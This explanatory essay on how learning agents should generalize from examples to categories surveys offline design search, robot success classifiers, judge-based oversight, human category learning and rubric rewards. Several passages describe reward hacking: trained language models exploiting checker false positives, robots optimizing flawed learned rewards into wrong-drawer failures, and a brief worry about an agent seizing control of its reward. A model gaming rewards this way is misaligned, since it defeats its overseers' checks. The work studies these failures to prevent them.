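Staying strictly close to known examples also rules out useful new ones, which matters more in engineering than in cooking. *Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) includes an artificial test of this tradeoff. The known designs lie between −1.5 and 1.5 on a single dimension, and the search proposes new ones between 1.55 and 3. The best design in the known range has a true value of about 1.40. There is a better one near 1.85, with a value of about 1.71, and a poor one near 2.58, with a value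 of about 0.42 that an optimistic model overestimates. Limiting the search to designs below 1.5 excludes both. A limit of 2 would exclude only the poor one, but the known designs give no basis for choosing that limit.

### A bad item inside the boundary

Narrowing a category removes many wrong items, but it may leave a few. Suppose the person in the number example meant primes, and the learner settled on the odd numbers from 3 to 19. Limiting the range reduces the wrong members from infinitely many to two, 9 and 15. But if the planner's score also favors numbers with many divisors, it will choose 15.

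Yudkowsky notes that a strong search for some other property within the conservative set may find the set's rare dangerous members. He suggests that the agent could also treat an item as unusual if it is the only one in the set with the special property the search targets. This soon becomes awkward, because every planned event is special at least in having been planned by the agent.

Language-model training provides some evidence that a single consistent scoring error can do serious damage. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews work on training models with automatic checkers that mark answers right or wrong. A consistent false positive triggered by "python" cut the share of problems solved on the first attempt from 85.6% to 0.6%. One triggered by the opening word "Certainly" left the share at 64.3%, and the model did not exploit one that fired only half the time. The damage depended on whether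 the model could reach the trigger and how reliably the checker rewarded it. A category boundary drawn narrowly around known examples may therefore help most by making the remaining errors hard to reach.

Developers often keep a system near approved behavior by training an imitator on a trusted person's actions, then penalizing the system for drifting away from the imitator. This method has a similar weakness. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) points out that an imitator can't learn with certainty what the person would never do, so it gives strange actions a small probability. The penalty for always taking an action to which the imitator gives probability q is ln(1/q). If q is one in a million, the penalty is only 13.8, and a large enough reward will outweigh it. The paper proposes using a pessimistic imitator, which excludes anything the person *might* never do. Sometimes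 this leaves no clearly acceptable action, so the system may keep needing human help indefinitely.

### Hoping for the right category, or checking it

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016) replied to Yudkowsky that the burrito problem covers two situations. In the first, people show the agent some burritos and hope that it generalizes as they intended. Christiano feels "hopeless" about this. In the second, a process such as a team of tasters and chemists can tell whether something is a burrito if given enough time, and the only worry is that the agent will mispredict the verdict. Christiano thinks that designers don't have to build in conservatism in this second case. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy category to learn, an agent rewarded by the verdicts will learn it and stay inside it, because doubtful burritos risk losing reward.

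Yudkowsky found it odd to treat the checker as the easier problem, because generalizing cautiously from sample burritos seemed to him much simpler than defining a standard that covers every poison people could detect. He also asked what would stop the agent from seizing control of the reward or using a poison unknown to the checker's builders.

Christiano answered that the judge may need to be only modestly more powerful than the agent. If the judge examines 1% of the burritos, it can use fifty times the agent's resources on each one and still increase total resource use by only half. The judge can also examine a plan before the agent carries it out and inspect the computation that produced it. He did not think just asking the judge to rate the burrito would be enough, and he said the biggest open problem in his approach was finding a strategy that lets the judge win.

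Random checks at a 1% rate suit mistakes that an agent can make many times without serious harm while it learns. If a single burrito could be fatal, a 1% chance of inspecting it gives little protection, and a built-in reluctance to use new ingredients is worth having even when a good checker exists. Christiano's argument is persuasive for minor, repeatable mistakes, and most of the experiments with robots involve mistakes of that kind.

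### Robots that learn success from examples

A *success classifier* learns to tell pictures of a finished task from other pictures, and its estimated probability of success becomes the robot's reward. The robot can easily exploit a classifier that stays fixed during training. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) took the missing negative examples from the robot's own search. Their method, VICE, repeats a cycle in which the robot acts, the classifier learns to separate the situations the robot reached from the success examples, and the robot trains on the revised score. If the robot finds a trick that merely resembles success, the trick becomes a negative example in the next round. The robot's real successes also become negative examples, but they look like the positive ones, so the classifier cannot give them the lowest scores.

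Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose negative examples came from random movement. The table gives the average final distance from the goal over five runs, for the version whose objective is success at every step. The last column is for robots that received the true success signal.

| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
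| Four-legged robot crawling to a spot | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Arm pushing an object | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The crawling robot started 3 meters from its goal, so it made little progress with the fixed classifier. VICE outperformed even the true signal on two tasks, probably because its score rises gradually as the robot approaches the goal, while the true signal stays at zero until the robot arrives. VICE needed between 500 and 10,000 success examples per task.

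Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, reduced that to 80 by also having a person answer questions. At regular intervals, the robot showed the person the unlabeled picture with the highest success score. Asking about the pictures the classifier was least sure of worked less well, since the aim was to remove false positives, which always have high scores. The team tested each method on a real robot arm, with ten trials on each of three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box and putting a book on a shelf. The fixed classifier never succeeded. On the three tasks, in that order, VICE alone succeeded in 0%, 100% and 60% of trials, and questions alone in 60%, 100% and 0%. The two combined succeeded in every trial, with 25 to 75 questions per task.

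These results are good evidence for combining positive examples with negatives from the search, but weaker evidence for drawing a narrow boundary around positive examples alone, which nobody tested here. The person also judged the same kind of image that the classifier received, so a claw held in front of the camera could have led both to the wrong judgment.

People can also label likely tricks before the robot performs them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes a method that invents high-reward situations and asks a person about them. In a simple navigation task, the comparison methods learned to value continuing up and to the right past the goal. The person's labels on the invented situations corrected this, and the agent went to the goal.

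*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) also directly supports erring on the narrow side. It compares two kinds of flawed reward for agents that follow instructions. One omitted some rewards for reaching real subgoals, and the other rewarded every real subgoal but also gave a small bonus of 0.1 at some wrong locations. The missing rewards did less harm than the false ones.

Researchers still update the classifier during the search. *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning, describes this as a contest like the one in a generative adversarial network, where one network produces fakes and another learns to spot them. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) introduces a reward that is learned from the robot's own attempts and their final outcomes and can keep changing as the robot improves. *PAKT* (2026) uses a separate classifier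 for each of four assembly tasks, including peg insertion, and gives a reward of 1 whenever the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.85. Raising that estimate from 0.86 to 0.99 adds no reward, so the robot has less incentive to exaggerate whatever looks like success, although a false positive just above the threshold still earns the full reward.

### When the wrong drawer looks like progress

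Some developers now use general reward models, which score video of any task against a written instruction. *Robometer* (2026), which introduces one, reports that an earlier model called RoboReward often gave the top score of 5 when a robot handled the wrong object. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar fault in Robometer and measured what happens when a robot trains on Robometer's scores.

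The task was to open the middle drawer. Training on Robometer's score raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the upper drawer instead by 10.9 points. Someone who tracked only the success rate would have thought this training was working. Training on the simulator's true completion signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error.

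Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy test, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most of the failures were attempts that achieved almost nothing and were easy to mark down. Against wrong-drawer failures, it scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training with a penalty on drift. Under light optimization pressure, an outcome becomes more common when its average score is higher than the average of the outcomes it can replace. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, so successes and wrong-drawer failures should both replace attempts that went nowhere. The same rule predicted results for a block-stacking task before training began. The rate of stacking the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in the one arrangement where the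 rule predicted an increase, and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

Two repairs bear on how strict a boundary should be. The first, a very conservative rule, gave no reward if any object not named in the instruction had moved. It failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudge the other drawers. The second put the unnamed objects back in their starting positions inside the simulator, rendered the scene again and scored the new images. With this reward, wrong-cube stacking fell to zero and success at stacking rose from 19% to 82%. On a physical robot, policies trained on the original Robometer score opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 10.8% for policies trained on the repaired score.

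The repair worked because the researchers already knew which difference the score did not reflect, and because they could reset the objects, which is easy in a simulator. They would not know what to reset for a danger that nobody has noticed, like the first poisoned burrito.

### Designs beyond the data

Engineers who search for new designs using a fixed dataset cannot have candidates checked during the search. In *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021) also use the search to generate negative examples. They start from known designs and take 50 steps in the direction that raises the model's predicted score. They then train the model to predict lower scores for the resulting designs and higher scores for the known ones, while still fitting the data. A setting controls the strength of this correction, and if it is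 too high, the search cannot leave the dataset.

The method was best or statistically tied for best on four of seven tasks. Its average score was 0.985, against 0.852 for the next method, on a scale where 1 is the best design in the full dataset, including designs hidden from the learner. These results count only the best of 128 proposals. The median proposal averaged 0.590, only slightly above the next-highest method's 0.574, so an engineer who could build just one design should expect a much lower score.

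The advantage has not lasted. Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared 24 methods on six tasks in *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization*. Conservative objective models had an average rank of 15.3, slightly worse than the 14.0 of a plain search with no conservatism. However, average rank doesn't show how badly a method fails. On a task to design a four-legged robot's body, the plain search scored 0.293, worse than the best design it started with (0.565), while the conservative model scored 0.878. On a superconductor task, the plain search did slightly better, scoring 0.505 to the conservative model's 0.481. Conservatism seems to help where the model's errors are large and to reduce scores slightly elsewhere.

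The new method in that comparison, SPADE, measures closeness to stored examples directly. It looks up the ten known designs nearest to a candidate, pulls the predicted score toward their average, and raises the model's uncertainty as the distance grows. The search then maximizes the predicted score minus a penalty for uncertainty. SPADE had the best average rank, 2.8. The runner-up, at 5.0, instead learns to turn poor designs into good ones.

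Yang and colleagues also ran SPADE without the closeness term. Scores fell on all six tasks, by 0.008 to 0.040, though on three of them the drop was smaller than the standard error. Even so, SPADE lost its lead on two robot-design tasks. It scored 0.952 against the runner-up's 0.965 on the four-legged robot, and the two tied at 0.972 on the other task. Some engineers use a hard limit instead. In *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025), the search cannot choose a wing shape whose distance from its 20 nearest known shapes exceeds a fixed threshold.

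SPADE's gentler pull toward known designs still let it find useful new ones. Its best design for the four-legged robot scored 0.978, far above any design in its training data. But closeness to known designs was easy to measure in these benchmarks because they record every feature the search can change. It would be harder to measure in a kitchen that never records toxin.

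## The case for prototypes and ideals

A person who cannot list every dimension that matters may still be able to point to one very good burrito. If an agent scores candidates by their similarity to that prototype, the score falls in every direction away from it, so a search for the highest score leads to the prototype. In the running example, the prototype was 7 inches long, and more optimization pressure would bring the agent's choice closer to 7 inches instead of pushing it toward 20.

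As the burrito calculations showed, this stopping place can disappear when the agent uses the relative score. The kind of score a system learns depends partly on the people whose judgments it learns from. Learning those judgments accurately will give the system a stopping place if people's ratings of examples peak somewhere and then decline, but not if the ratings keep rising with distance from the alternatives.

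### Average members and ideal ones

In 1985 Lawrence Barsalou reported that people judge how typical something is of a category that serves a goal, such as clothes to wear in the snow, by how close it is to an *ideal*, the value that serves the goal best. Closeness to the category's average made no difference. For everyday kinds of things, the best examples were largely those nearest the average, as psychologists had long assumed was true of categories in general. *How Goals Shape Category Acquisition* (Davis and Love, 2008) gives celery as a highly typical example of foods to eat on a diet, where the ideal is zero calories. It also mentions research in which tree experts considered a tree more typical the less weedy it was.

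An ideal can stop a search only if its dimension has a limit. No food has fewer than zero calories, but a snow coat can always be warmer, and one chosen only for warmth might be too heavy to walk in. Even the calorie ideal is risky by itself, because a plate of ice cubes meets it. To be safe, it would also have to specify everything else that matters about a meal.

Kim and Murphy disputed Barsalou's finding in 2011. In their studies, adults consistently judged average examples to be representative, even in goal-based categories, and showed no sign of judging ideal examples that way. The results may differ partly because people interpreted the question differently. Someone can believe that celery is the best thing to eat on a diet but that low-fat yogurt gives a better idea of what dieters eat. An agent may therefore get a different target if it asks people for a representative example than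 if it asks for the best one.

### How a rival category moves the center

Even people who aim for the average misremember it, and they tend to err in one direction. The psychologist Robert Goldstone (1996) distinguished *isolated* concepts, which people describe without reference to other concepts, from *interrelated* ones, which they describe by comparison. For a burrito, "a filled roll about 7 inches long" is an isolated description and "the long kind of roll" is an interrelated one. Learners tended to form interrelated concepts when they looked for features that separate two categories or when the two alternated often, and isolated concepts when they tried to picture each category.

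Members of an interrelated concept fit it better when they are *caricatures*, meaning they are exaggerated away from the contrasting category. For example, a 10-inch burrito fits "the long kind of roll" better than a 7-inch one.

Davis and Love explain this exaggeration by the way people learn from mistakes. Their model gives each category a center, μ, which begins at the average. An item at x activates the category by

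a = exp(−(x − μ)² / 2s²) / (s√(2π))

where s sets how widely the category responds. Feedback on the item then sets a target, t, for that activation. If the item is not a member, t is zero. If it is a member, t is a fixed value α, unless the activation is already higher, in which case nothing changes. The center moves by

Δμ = η · (t − a) · (x − μ) · exp(−(x − μ)² / 2s²) / (s³√(2π))

where η is the learning rate.

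Suppose the burrito center is at 7 inches and the learner sees a rejected 4-inch roll. The activation is above its target of zero, so t − a is negative. The roll is shorter than the center, so x − μ is negative too. Their product is positive, so the center moves up, away from the roll. Accepted burritos pull it back. As the center moves away, the rejects activate the category less and push less, until the two forces balance.

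With s = 2, α equal to the highest possible activation and small learning steps, the center settles at about 7.4 inches after training on the six original examples. If the rejected rolls had been 4, 5 and 6 inches long, so that the two categories overlapped at 6, the center would settle at about 8.4 inches, which is longer than any burrito the person accepted. A planner's search would still have a place to stop, but nobody would have checked a burrito of that length.

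Davis and Love taught 188 students four categories of rectangles that varied in height and in the position of a vertical line. The category averages were 6 mm apart on each dimension. Some students only had to choose between categories that differed on one dimension. Afterward, they adjusted a rectangle to match the average member of each category. The averages they produced were 1.7 mm too far from the rival category on that dimension, and 0.7 mm too close to the neighboring category on the other.

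The model predicted the direction of the main shift but not the size of every shift. Davis and Love fitted it to the 1.7 mm shift, then used it to predict the shifts in two other groups. For students who alternated between the two kinds of choice, it predicted 1.0 mm, close to the actual 0.9 mm. For students who chose among all four categories at once, it predicted 2.1 mm, about twice the actual shift.

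The same distortion occurs with familiar topics. *Memory for Category Information Is Idealized Through Contrast With Competing Options* (Davis and Love, 2010) extended the work to energy sources and politics. According to the UT Austin News article *People Likely to Form Extreme Perceptions of Reality While Learning*, students who compared coal plants with wind plants thought coal was dirtier and wind cleaner than they were. Most students who compared wind with solar, which both pollute little, had a realistic idea of each.

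In *Contrast Categories Elicit Illusory Correlations When Learning Social Groups* (2023), Levering, Mross and colleagues kept one category the same and changed only the category learned alongside it. Their 147 participants learned to assign students to two residence halls using scores from 0 to 10 on three traits. One hall always averaged 5.0 on the trait that separated the two. Participants who learned it alongside a lower-scoring hall remembered its average as 5.8, and those who learned it alongside a higher-scoring hall remembered it as 4.3.

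The distortion also affected a trait on which the halls did not differ. Participants estimated the hall's average social score at 4.1 when it was the more academic of the two and at 6.9 when it was the less academic. The true average was 5.0 both times.

The rejected burritos therefore help set the target. A person who has rejected only small rolls may come to think of a good burrito as longer than the accepted ones were, and a person who has rejected only giant ones may think of it as shorter. An agent would aim for a different length depending on whose description it learned from, even if both people had accepted the same burritos. Levering and colleagues cite work by Goldstone and others suggesting that the effect weakens as the categories move further apart, so near misses, which best show where the boundary is, may also distort the target most.

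Learning what a category is not may help less with atypical items than with typical ones. Altenhof and Lupyan (2025), in *The role of contrast in category learning*, taught students four categories of unfamiliar shapes and contrasted each with only one of its two neighbors. Students later distinguished each category from that neighbor more accurately than from the other. The advantage was smaller for atypical shapes, which had not appeared in training.

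People sometimes exaggerate what they remember even when there is no rival category to distinguish it from. In *Caricaturing Shapes in Visual Memory* (2024), Sun, Han and Firestone showed people a random shape for 1.2 seconds and, two seconds later, had them adjust a copy to match it. The originals averaged 0.52 and the copies 0.59 on a scale from 0 (smoothest) to 1 (most irregular). The exaggeration grew when each person's copy became the next person's original. *Representational shifts made visible* (2014) reports that remembered colors similarly shift away from the prototype. A search in which each step starts from someone's memory of the last result could therefore drift even if everyone tried to reproduce that result faithfully.

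### Choosing squares outside the training range

In the rectangle and residence-hall experiments, the remembered averages moved but stayed within the range of the examples. Silliman and Kurtz (2021), in *Extrapolation Under Caricatured Representations*, tested whether people's best example can lie outside that range.

In the first experiment, students learned to sort gray squares into two groups by shading. The cover story was that the squares were versions of one hieroglyph from two related cultures. Each group had ten squares, about four of which were easy to confuse with the other group's. After 100 trials with feedback, accuracy reached about 70%. The students then saw pairs of squares from the same group and picked the more representative one. The instructions described a representative square as a good example of its category, as a robin is a good example of a bird and an ostrich a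 poor one.

In the most important pairs, one square was an *extrapolation item*, with a shade outside the range seen in training, and the other had a shade inside it. Of 65 students, 54 chose the extrapolation item for one group and 55 for the other. A programming error left out one training square and showed another twice, but this affected only one group of squares, and the results for the two groups were almost identical.

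An earlier experiment by Nosofsky seemed to show the opposite. His participants preferred items they had seen to more extreme ones they had not. But they had seen those items especially often, and Silliman and Kurtz point out that frequency also makes an item seem typical.

Two explanations fit the first experiment. People may judge squares by their distance from a boundary between the groups, in which case they should always favor the most extreme square. Or they may compare squares with a prototype that has moved a little past the edge of the examples, in which case they should favor a square close to the prototype over a much more extreme one.

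To separate these explanations, Silliman and Kurtz ran a second experiment with far more extreme squares. Size now distinguished the groups, and the training squares ran from 3.52 to 6.58 cm. The most extreme test squares were 0.5 cm and 16 cm, limits set by what people could see and by the size of their screens. The last column of the table compares these extremes with two milder squares that were also outside the training range.

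| Most extreme square | Chosen over a square inside the range | Chosen over two milder squares outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Shading, first group | 54 of 65 | 49 and 45 of 65 |
| Shading, second group | 55 of 65 | 54 and 52 of 65 |
| Size, 0.5 cm | 48 of 74 | 41 and 44 of 74 |
| Size, 16 cm | 54 of 74 | 53 and 51 of 74 |

Participants still preferred the extremes, which favors the boundary explanation. But a plain boundary doesn't explain why the preference dropped from about 84% to 65% for the small square and 73% for the large one, or why the preference over milder neighbors was statistically significant only for the large square. Silliman and Kurtz think movable prototypes explain this asymmetry better, because each category's prototype can settle at its own distance from the examples.

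Silliman and Kurtz reject the simpler idea that the small square did worse because it was less like the training squares, since it was closer to them in centimeters. But it was farther from them in proportion. It was a seventh as wide as the smallest training square, while the large square was 2.4 times as wide as the largest. If people compare sizes by ratio, similarity to the training squares could explain the asymmetry. Silliman and Kurtz cite evidence against this, that perceived length grows linearly with actual length.

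The 16 cm square is also hard to explain with a movable prototype. If people compare sizes in centimeters, the prototype would have to be wider than about 11 cm for that square to be closer to it than a square inside the training range. Error-driven learning moved the burrito center only slightly past the longest example, and the push from the rejects fades with distance, so this process seems unlikely to move a prototype that far.

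Silliman and Kurtz also consider their results incompatible with ordinary exemplar models, since every stored example lies inside the training range. This objection is strong if people judge by the absolute score, but weaker if they judge by the relative score, which can be higher for a 20-inch burrito than for a 7-inch one using stored examples alone. Silliman and Kurtz acknowledge that exemplar models with Gaussian similarity might account for the results, and say that simulations are needed to settle the question.

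The students may also have differed from one another, with some using a boundary and others a prototype. In the second experiment, 26 of 74 preferred the square inside the range to the 0.5 cm one, and 20 preferred it to the 16 cm one. The results exclude about 23% of the students in that experiment, who did no better than chance by the end of training and might have chosen differently.

These results don't show that anyone would accept a 16 cm square, because the students had to pick one square from each pair. In the second experiment, they were told that the squares were sheet metal from two companies, but they weren't asked whether a customer would take a sheet that size. The squares had no purpose that an extreme one could fail to serve. A burrito does, so a person could agree that a 20-inch burrito is a better example of "the long kind of roll" and still send it back.

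A designer could make the best example fall inside the range by adding rejected examples on the far side of the category. Silliman and Kurtz describe an earlier experiment by Levering and Kurtz in which the most typical members depended on whether a category was at one end of the range or between two others. A few rejected 12-inch rolls might therefore lead people, and systems that learn from them, to stop near 7 inches. This works only for dimensions on which the designer already knows that an item can go too far.

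### What people make when they search

Researchers chose the test items in all these experiments. Other experiments let people search for good examples themselves, which is closer to what a planner does.

Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010), in *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, turned a series of choices into a search. A computer shows a person two objects and asks which one belongs to a category. It keeps the chosen object and pairs it with a random variation for the next round. Let f(x) be how well object x fits the category. Sanborn and colleagues assume that choices follow the relative-score formula, with two objects in place of two categories, so the person picks a new object x* over the current object x with probability

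f(x*)^γ / (f(x*)^γ + f(x)^γ)

In the long run, each object then appears with a frequency proportional to f(x)^γ. When γ is 1, the procedure samples from the category, and an object that fits twice as well appears twice as often. As γ grows, the procedure becomes a search for the object that fits best. Raising γ gathers the objects around the peak of f if it has one, but drives them to the limit of what the computer can draw if f keeps rising.

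Sanborn and colleagues first taught participants to tell fish-farm fish, whose heights clustered around 4.19 cm, from ocean fish, whose heights were spread evenly from 2.63 to 5.75 cm. The computer could draw fish from 0.03 to 8.35 cm tall. The searches began at three different heights and settled around the trained average. Neither their average nor their spread differed significantly from that of the training fish.

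This is good evidence that people can have a stopping place, but the experiment's design made one likely. Ocean fish could be shorter or taller than farm fish, so the farm fish category had a competing category on both sides. Sanborn and colleagues also excluded participants whose fish reached the smallest or largest available size, at least three people across this experiment and a follow-up. Their searches may have kept moving toward extreme sizes instead of settling.

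The next experiment used categories that people already had. Eight participants searched for giraffes, horses, cats and dogs among stick figures with nine adjustable features, such as neck length and head angle, making about a thousand choices per animal. The average figures were mostly recognizable. Neck length and angle distinguished the giraffes, horses had long heads, and cats had short heads and long tails.

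For comparison, the same people sorted random figures from a narrower range that earlier researchers had used. Another 80 people then chose between the average animal from the search and the one from the sorting task. They preferred the average from the search 99% of the time for giraffes, 73% for horses and 69% for dogs, but only 25% for cats.

The searches show that the earlier range was too narrow, but they are weak evidence that people prefer caricatures. Only 0.4% of the animal figures from the searches fell within that range, though a figure falls outside it if even one of its nine features does. If the features were independent, a 54% chance of each one being inside the range would produce the 0.4%. The full space was also about 3,800 times as large as the earlier range, so random figures would have landed in that range only about 0.03% of the time.

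*Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues, 2020) replaced the choice between two objects with a slider. For example, one person adjusts a single dimension of a color to make it as much like lavender as possible, and the next person starts from that color and adjusts another dimension. The researchers can also average several people's settings for the same slider before passing the color on, which cancels some of the noise in individual answers. If preferences follow a bell curve, averaging ten settings has the same effect as multiplying γ by ten. Averaging more settings brings the procedure closer to pure optimization.

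They tried this with eight color words, including "chocolate", "lavender" and "sunset". New participants rated how well each resulting color matched its word, from 1 to 4. Colors from the sliders scored higher than colors from two-way choices, and averaging ten settings at each step raised the ratings again and left fewer poor matches. In this experiment, stronger optimization produced colors closer to what people had in mind.

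Recorded speech gave similar results. Participants adjusted seven properties of a recorded sentence to make the speaker sound angry, happy or sad. The sad versions were slow with a narrow pitch range, the happy ones fast and high, and the angry ones fast and low with a falling pitch. Other listeners' ratings improved during the first pass through the seven properties, then leveled off with the intended emotion about 0.9 points above the others on a four-point scale.

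Musical chords show a problem with storing a category as one summary point. When participants adjusted three-note chords to sound pleasant, their choices clustered around many separate peaks. One peak was at 4 and 7 semitones above the lowest note, a major chord, and another was at 3 and 8, the same kind of chord with its notes rearranged. Their average is 3.5 and 7.5, which falls between the keys of a piano and away from the peaks. A prototype model that averaged these good examples would direct a search to a chord that few people chose. Storing a separate prototype for each peak would fix this, but the model would then have to learn how many peaks there are.

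Harrison and colleagues also had people search for faces that looked "attractive", "fun", "intelligent", "serious", "trustworthy" or "youthful". Participants adjusted ten dimensions of an image generator, with five people's settings averaged at each step. One pass through the ten dimensions was enough to produce faces that other people rated as good matches. The faces also reflected the generator's training data, which is probably part of why so many of them were white.

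These searches had limits that a planner may not have. The sliders could not move a face more than two standard deviations from the generator's average on any dimension, and colors have a maximum saturation and lightness. The experiments show that people can optimize within a sensible range without producing anything bizarre, but not what they would choose if the sliders went further.

The ratings also aren't an independent gold score, because one group adjusted a face until it looked trustworthy and another group agreed that it did. Harrison and colleagues warn against treating such judgments as facts, because participants may associate glasses with intelligence even though wearing glasses doesn't make anyone intelligent. Even if the search had found the face that people think looks most honest, an employer looking for an honest cashier would learn nothing from it.

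## The case for stating the rule

An employer looking for an honest cashier would do better with a rule, such as "the cash in the drawer matches the receipts after every shift". The rule specifies the feature that matters, so the cashier's face doesn't affect the result. It also applies to cashiers unlike any the employer has met. The rule "safe for a person to eat" works the same way for burritos. It excludes botulinum toxin, ricin and radioactive iodine without listing them, and it allows a new, harmless filling that a narrow boundary around five examples might exclude.

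General words can apply to new cases because their meaning comes from shared conventions, not from any single use. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, points out that people could not otherwise understand a sentence they had never heard before. Schauer, an American lawyer, knew nothing about corporate insolvency, but he expected to understand far more of a New Zealand statute on it, written in English, than of a provision written in French on free expression, a subject he knew better.

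### Turning written criteria into a reward

Developers of language models state rules in a *rubric*, a written list of weighted criteria that a judge model uses to grade an answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the production systems whose technical reports suggest that they use such criteria.

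Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each training question its own rubric. In one version of their method, the judge answers yes or no for each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

r = Σ wⱼ · cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight.

One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150. The rubric has two essential criteria (applying the formula and recommending about 150), weighted 1.0 each in training, three important ones weighted 0.7 each, one optional one weighted 0.3 and one pitfall to avoid weighted 0.9, for a total of 5.3.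 An answer that met every criterion except the recommended dose, which is what the doctor asked about, would score 4.3/5.3, or 0.81.

Adding up points is only one way to turn a rubric into a score. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the whole pattern of verdicts as evidence about a single underlying quality, which raised the average score by 1.7 points over a standard training method. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating, and this version performed best.

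Their results include a fairly direct comparison between a rule, in the form of a rubric, and a stored example, in the form of a reference answer. They trained the same small model on medical questions with different rewards and tested it on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when the judge that supplied its training reward rated answers with no guidance, 31.7% when the judge compared each answer with a reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge used a rubric that another model had written from the reference answer. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which may favor a model trained on them. In experiments that included a multiple-choice science test, the rubric's advantage over comparison with a reference answer was consistent but small.

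Yes-or-no criteria also limit what a planner can gain by exaggerating, since an answer gets no extra reward for passing a criterion by a wide margin. But many answers may reach the maximum reward of 1, and the score then can't distinguish excellent answers from very good ones, which are the comparisons that matter most under strong optimization.

### Errors at the top of the scale

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes that argument with a theorem about training that maximizes the proxy score r minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The optimal model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β means more optimization pressure.

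Suppose true quality is an answer's rank among the starting model's own answers, so that 0.7 means better than 70% of them. Zhang and colleagues assume that the proxy score depends only on true quality and is also spread evenly from 0 to 1. The proxy can then put answers in the wrong order, but it can't change the overall distribution of scores. After training, the expected true quality is

∫₀¹ q(u) · e^(u/β) du / (β(e^(1/β) − 1))

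where q(u) is the true quality of answers with proxy score u. The exponential gives high-scoring answers far more weight. At β = 0.1, an answer with a proxy score of 1 gets about 150 times the weight of one that scores 0.5. At β = 0.01, it gets about 22,000 times the weight of one that scores 0.9.

For a correct proxy, q(u) = u, and the formula gives 0.900 at β = 0.1 and 0.990 at β = 0.01. Using a correct proxy to pick the best of 9 answers and the best of 99 gives the same averages, respectively.

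Now suppose the proxy reverses the order of the best tenth of answers. Then q(u) is still u up to 0.9, but above that it is 1.9 − u, so the best answer gets a proxy score of only 0.9. At β = 0.01, nearly all the weight falls on answers in the reversed part. Their average proxy score is 0.99, so their average true quality is 1.9 − 0.99 = 0.91.

| β | Correct proxy | Best tenth reversed | Worst tenth reversed |
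|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.890 | 0.900 |
| 0.04 | 0.960 | 0.925 | 0.960 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.910 | 0.990 |
| approaching 0 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

Reversing the order of the worst tenth makes no visible difference. Reversing the best tenth does little harm under light pressure, but as pressure increases, true quality peaks at about 0.925 and then declines while the proxy score keeps rising. The decline is mild because the search can end no lower than the bottom of the best tenth. If the proxy reversed the best half, true quality would eventually fall to 0.5.

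The assumption that the proxy depends only on true quality excludes the errors that have caused most of the problems so far. Two burritos of equal quality must get the same score, so the theorem doesn't cover a bad burrito that happens to look perfect. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of such an error, in which a model produces three answers with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2% and true quality of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward depends partly on an irrelevant score that is highest for the rare answer, so the three rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. With the same training formula, average quality rises from 0.74 before training to 0.82 at β = 0.1, then falls to 0.78 at β = 0.01 and 0.40 at β = 0.001.

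Both examples support the claim that errors at the top of the *proxy* scale matter most, but they need different repairs. A better ordering of the best answers fixes the reversed tenth. The rare bad answer remains a problem until someone notices it and lowers its score.

### Comparing two excellent answers

The starting model rarely produces excellent answers, so a developer who wants to study them has to get them from stronger models. A reward model trained on those answers may learn the stronger models' style instead of what makes the answers good. Zhang and colleagues argue that a rubric avoids this because its criteria cover only what matters.

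In their method, GPT-4.1 writes a first rubric from the question alone. It then looks for what distinguishes two answers and adds, splits, rewrites or deletes criteria accordingly. In the repeated version, each round scores a pool of answers with the current rubric and uses the top two as the next pair, so it works on the answers that are hardest to separate with that rubric.

One question describes a girl with chills, double vision and a history of pain at the inner corner of the eye. Two answers diagnosed an infected clot in a vein behind the eye and called it an emergency, and each scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric added criteria for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis and for noting that the clot may affect other nerves. Only one answer met them, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

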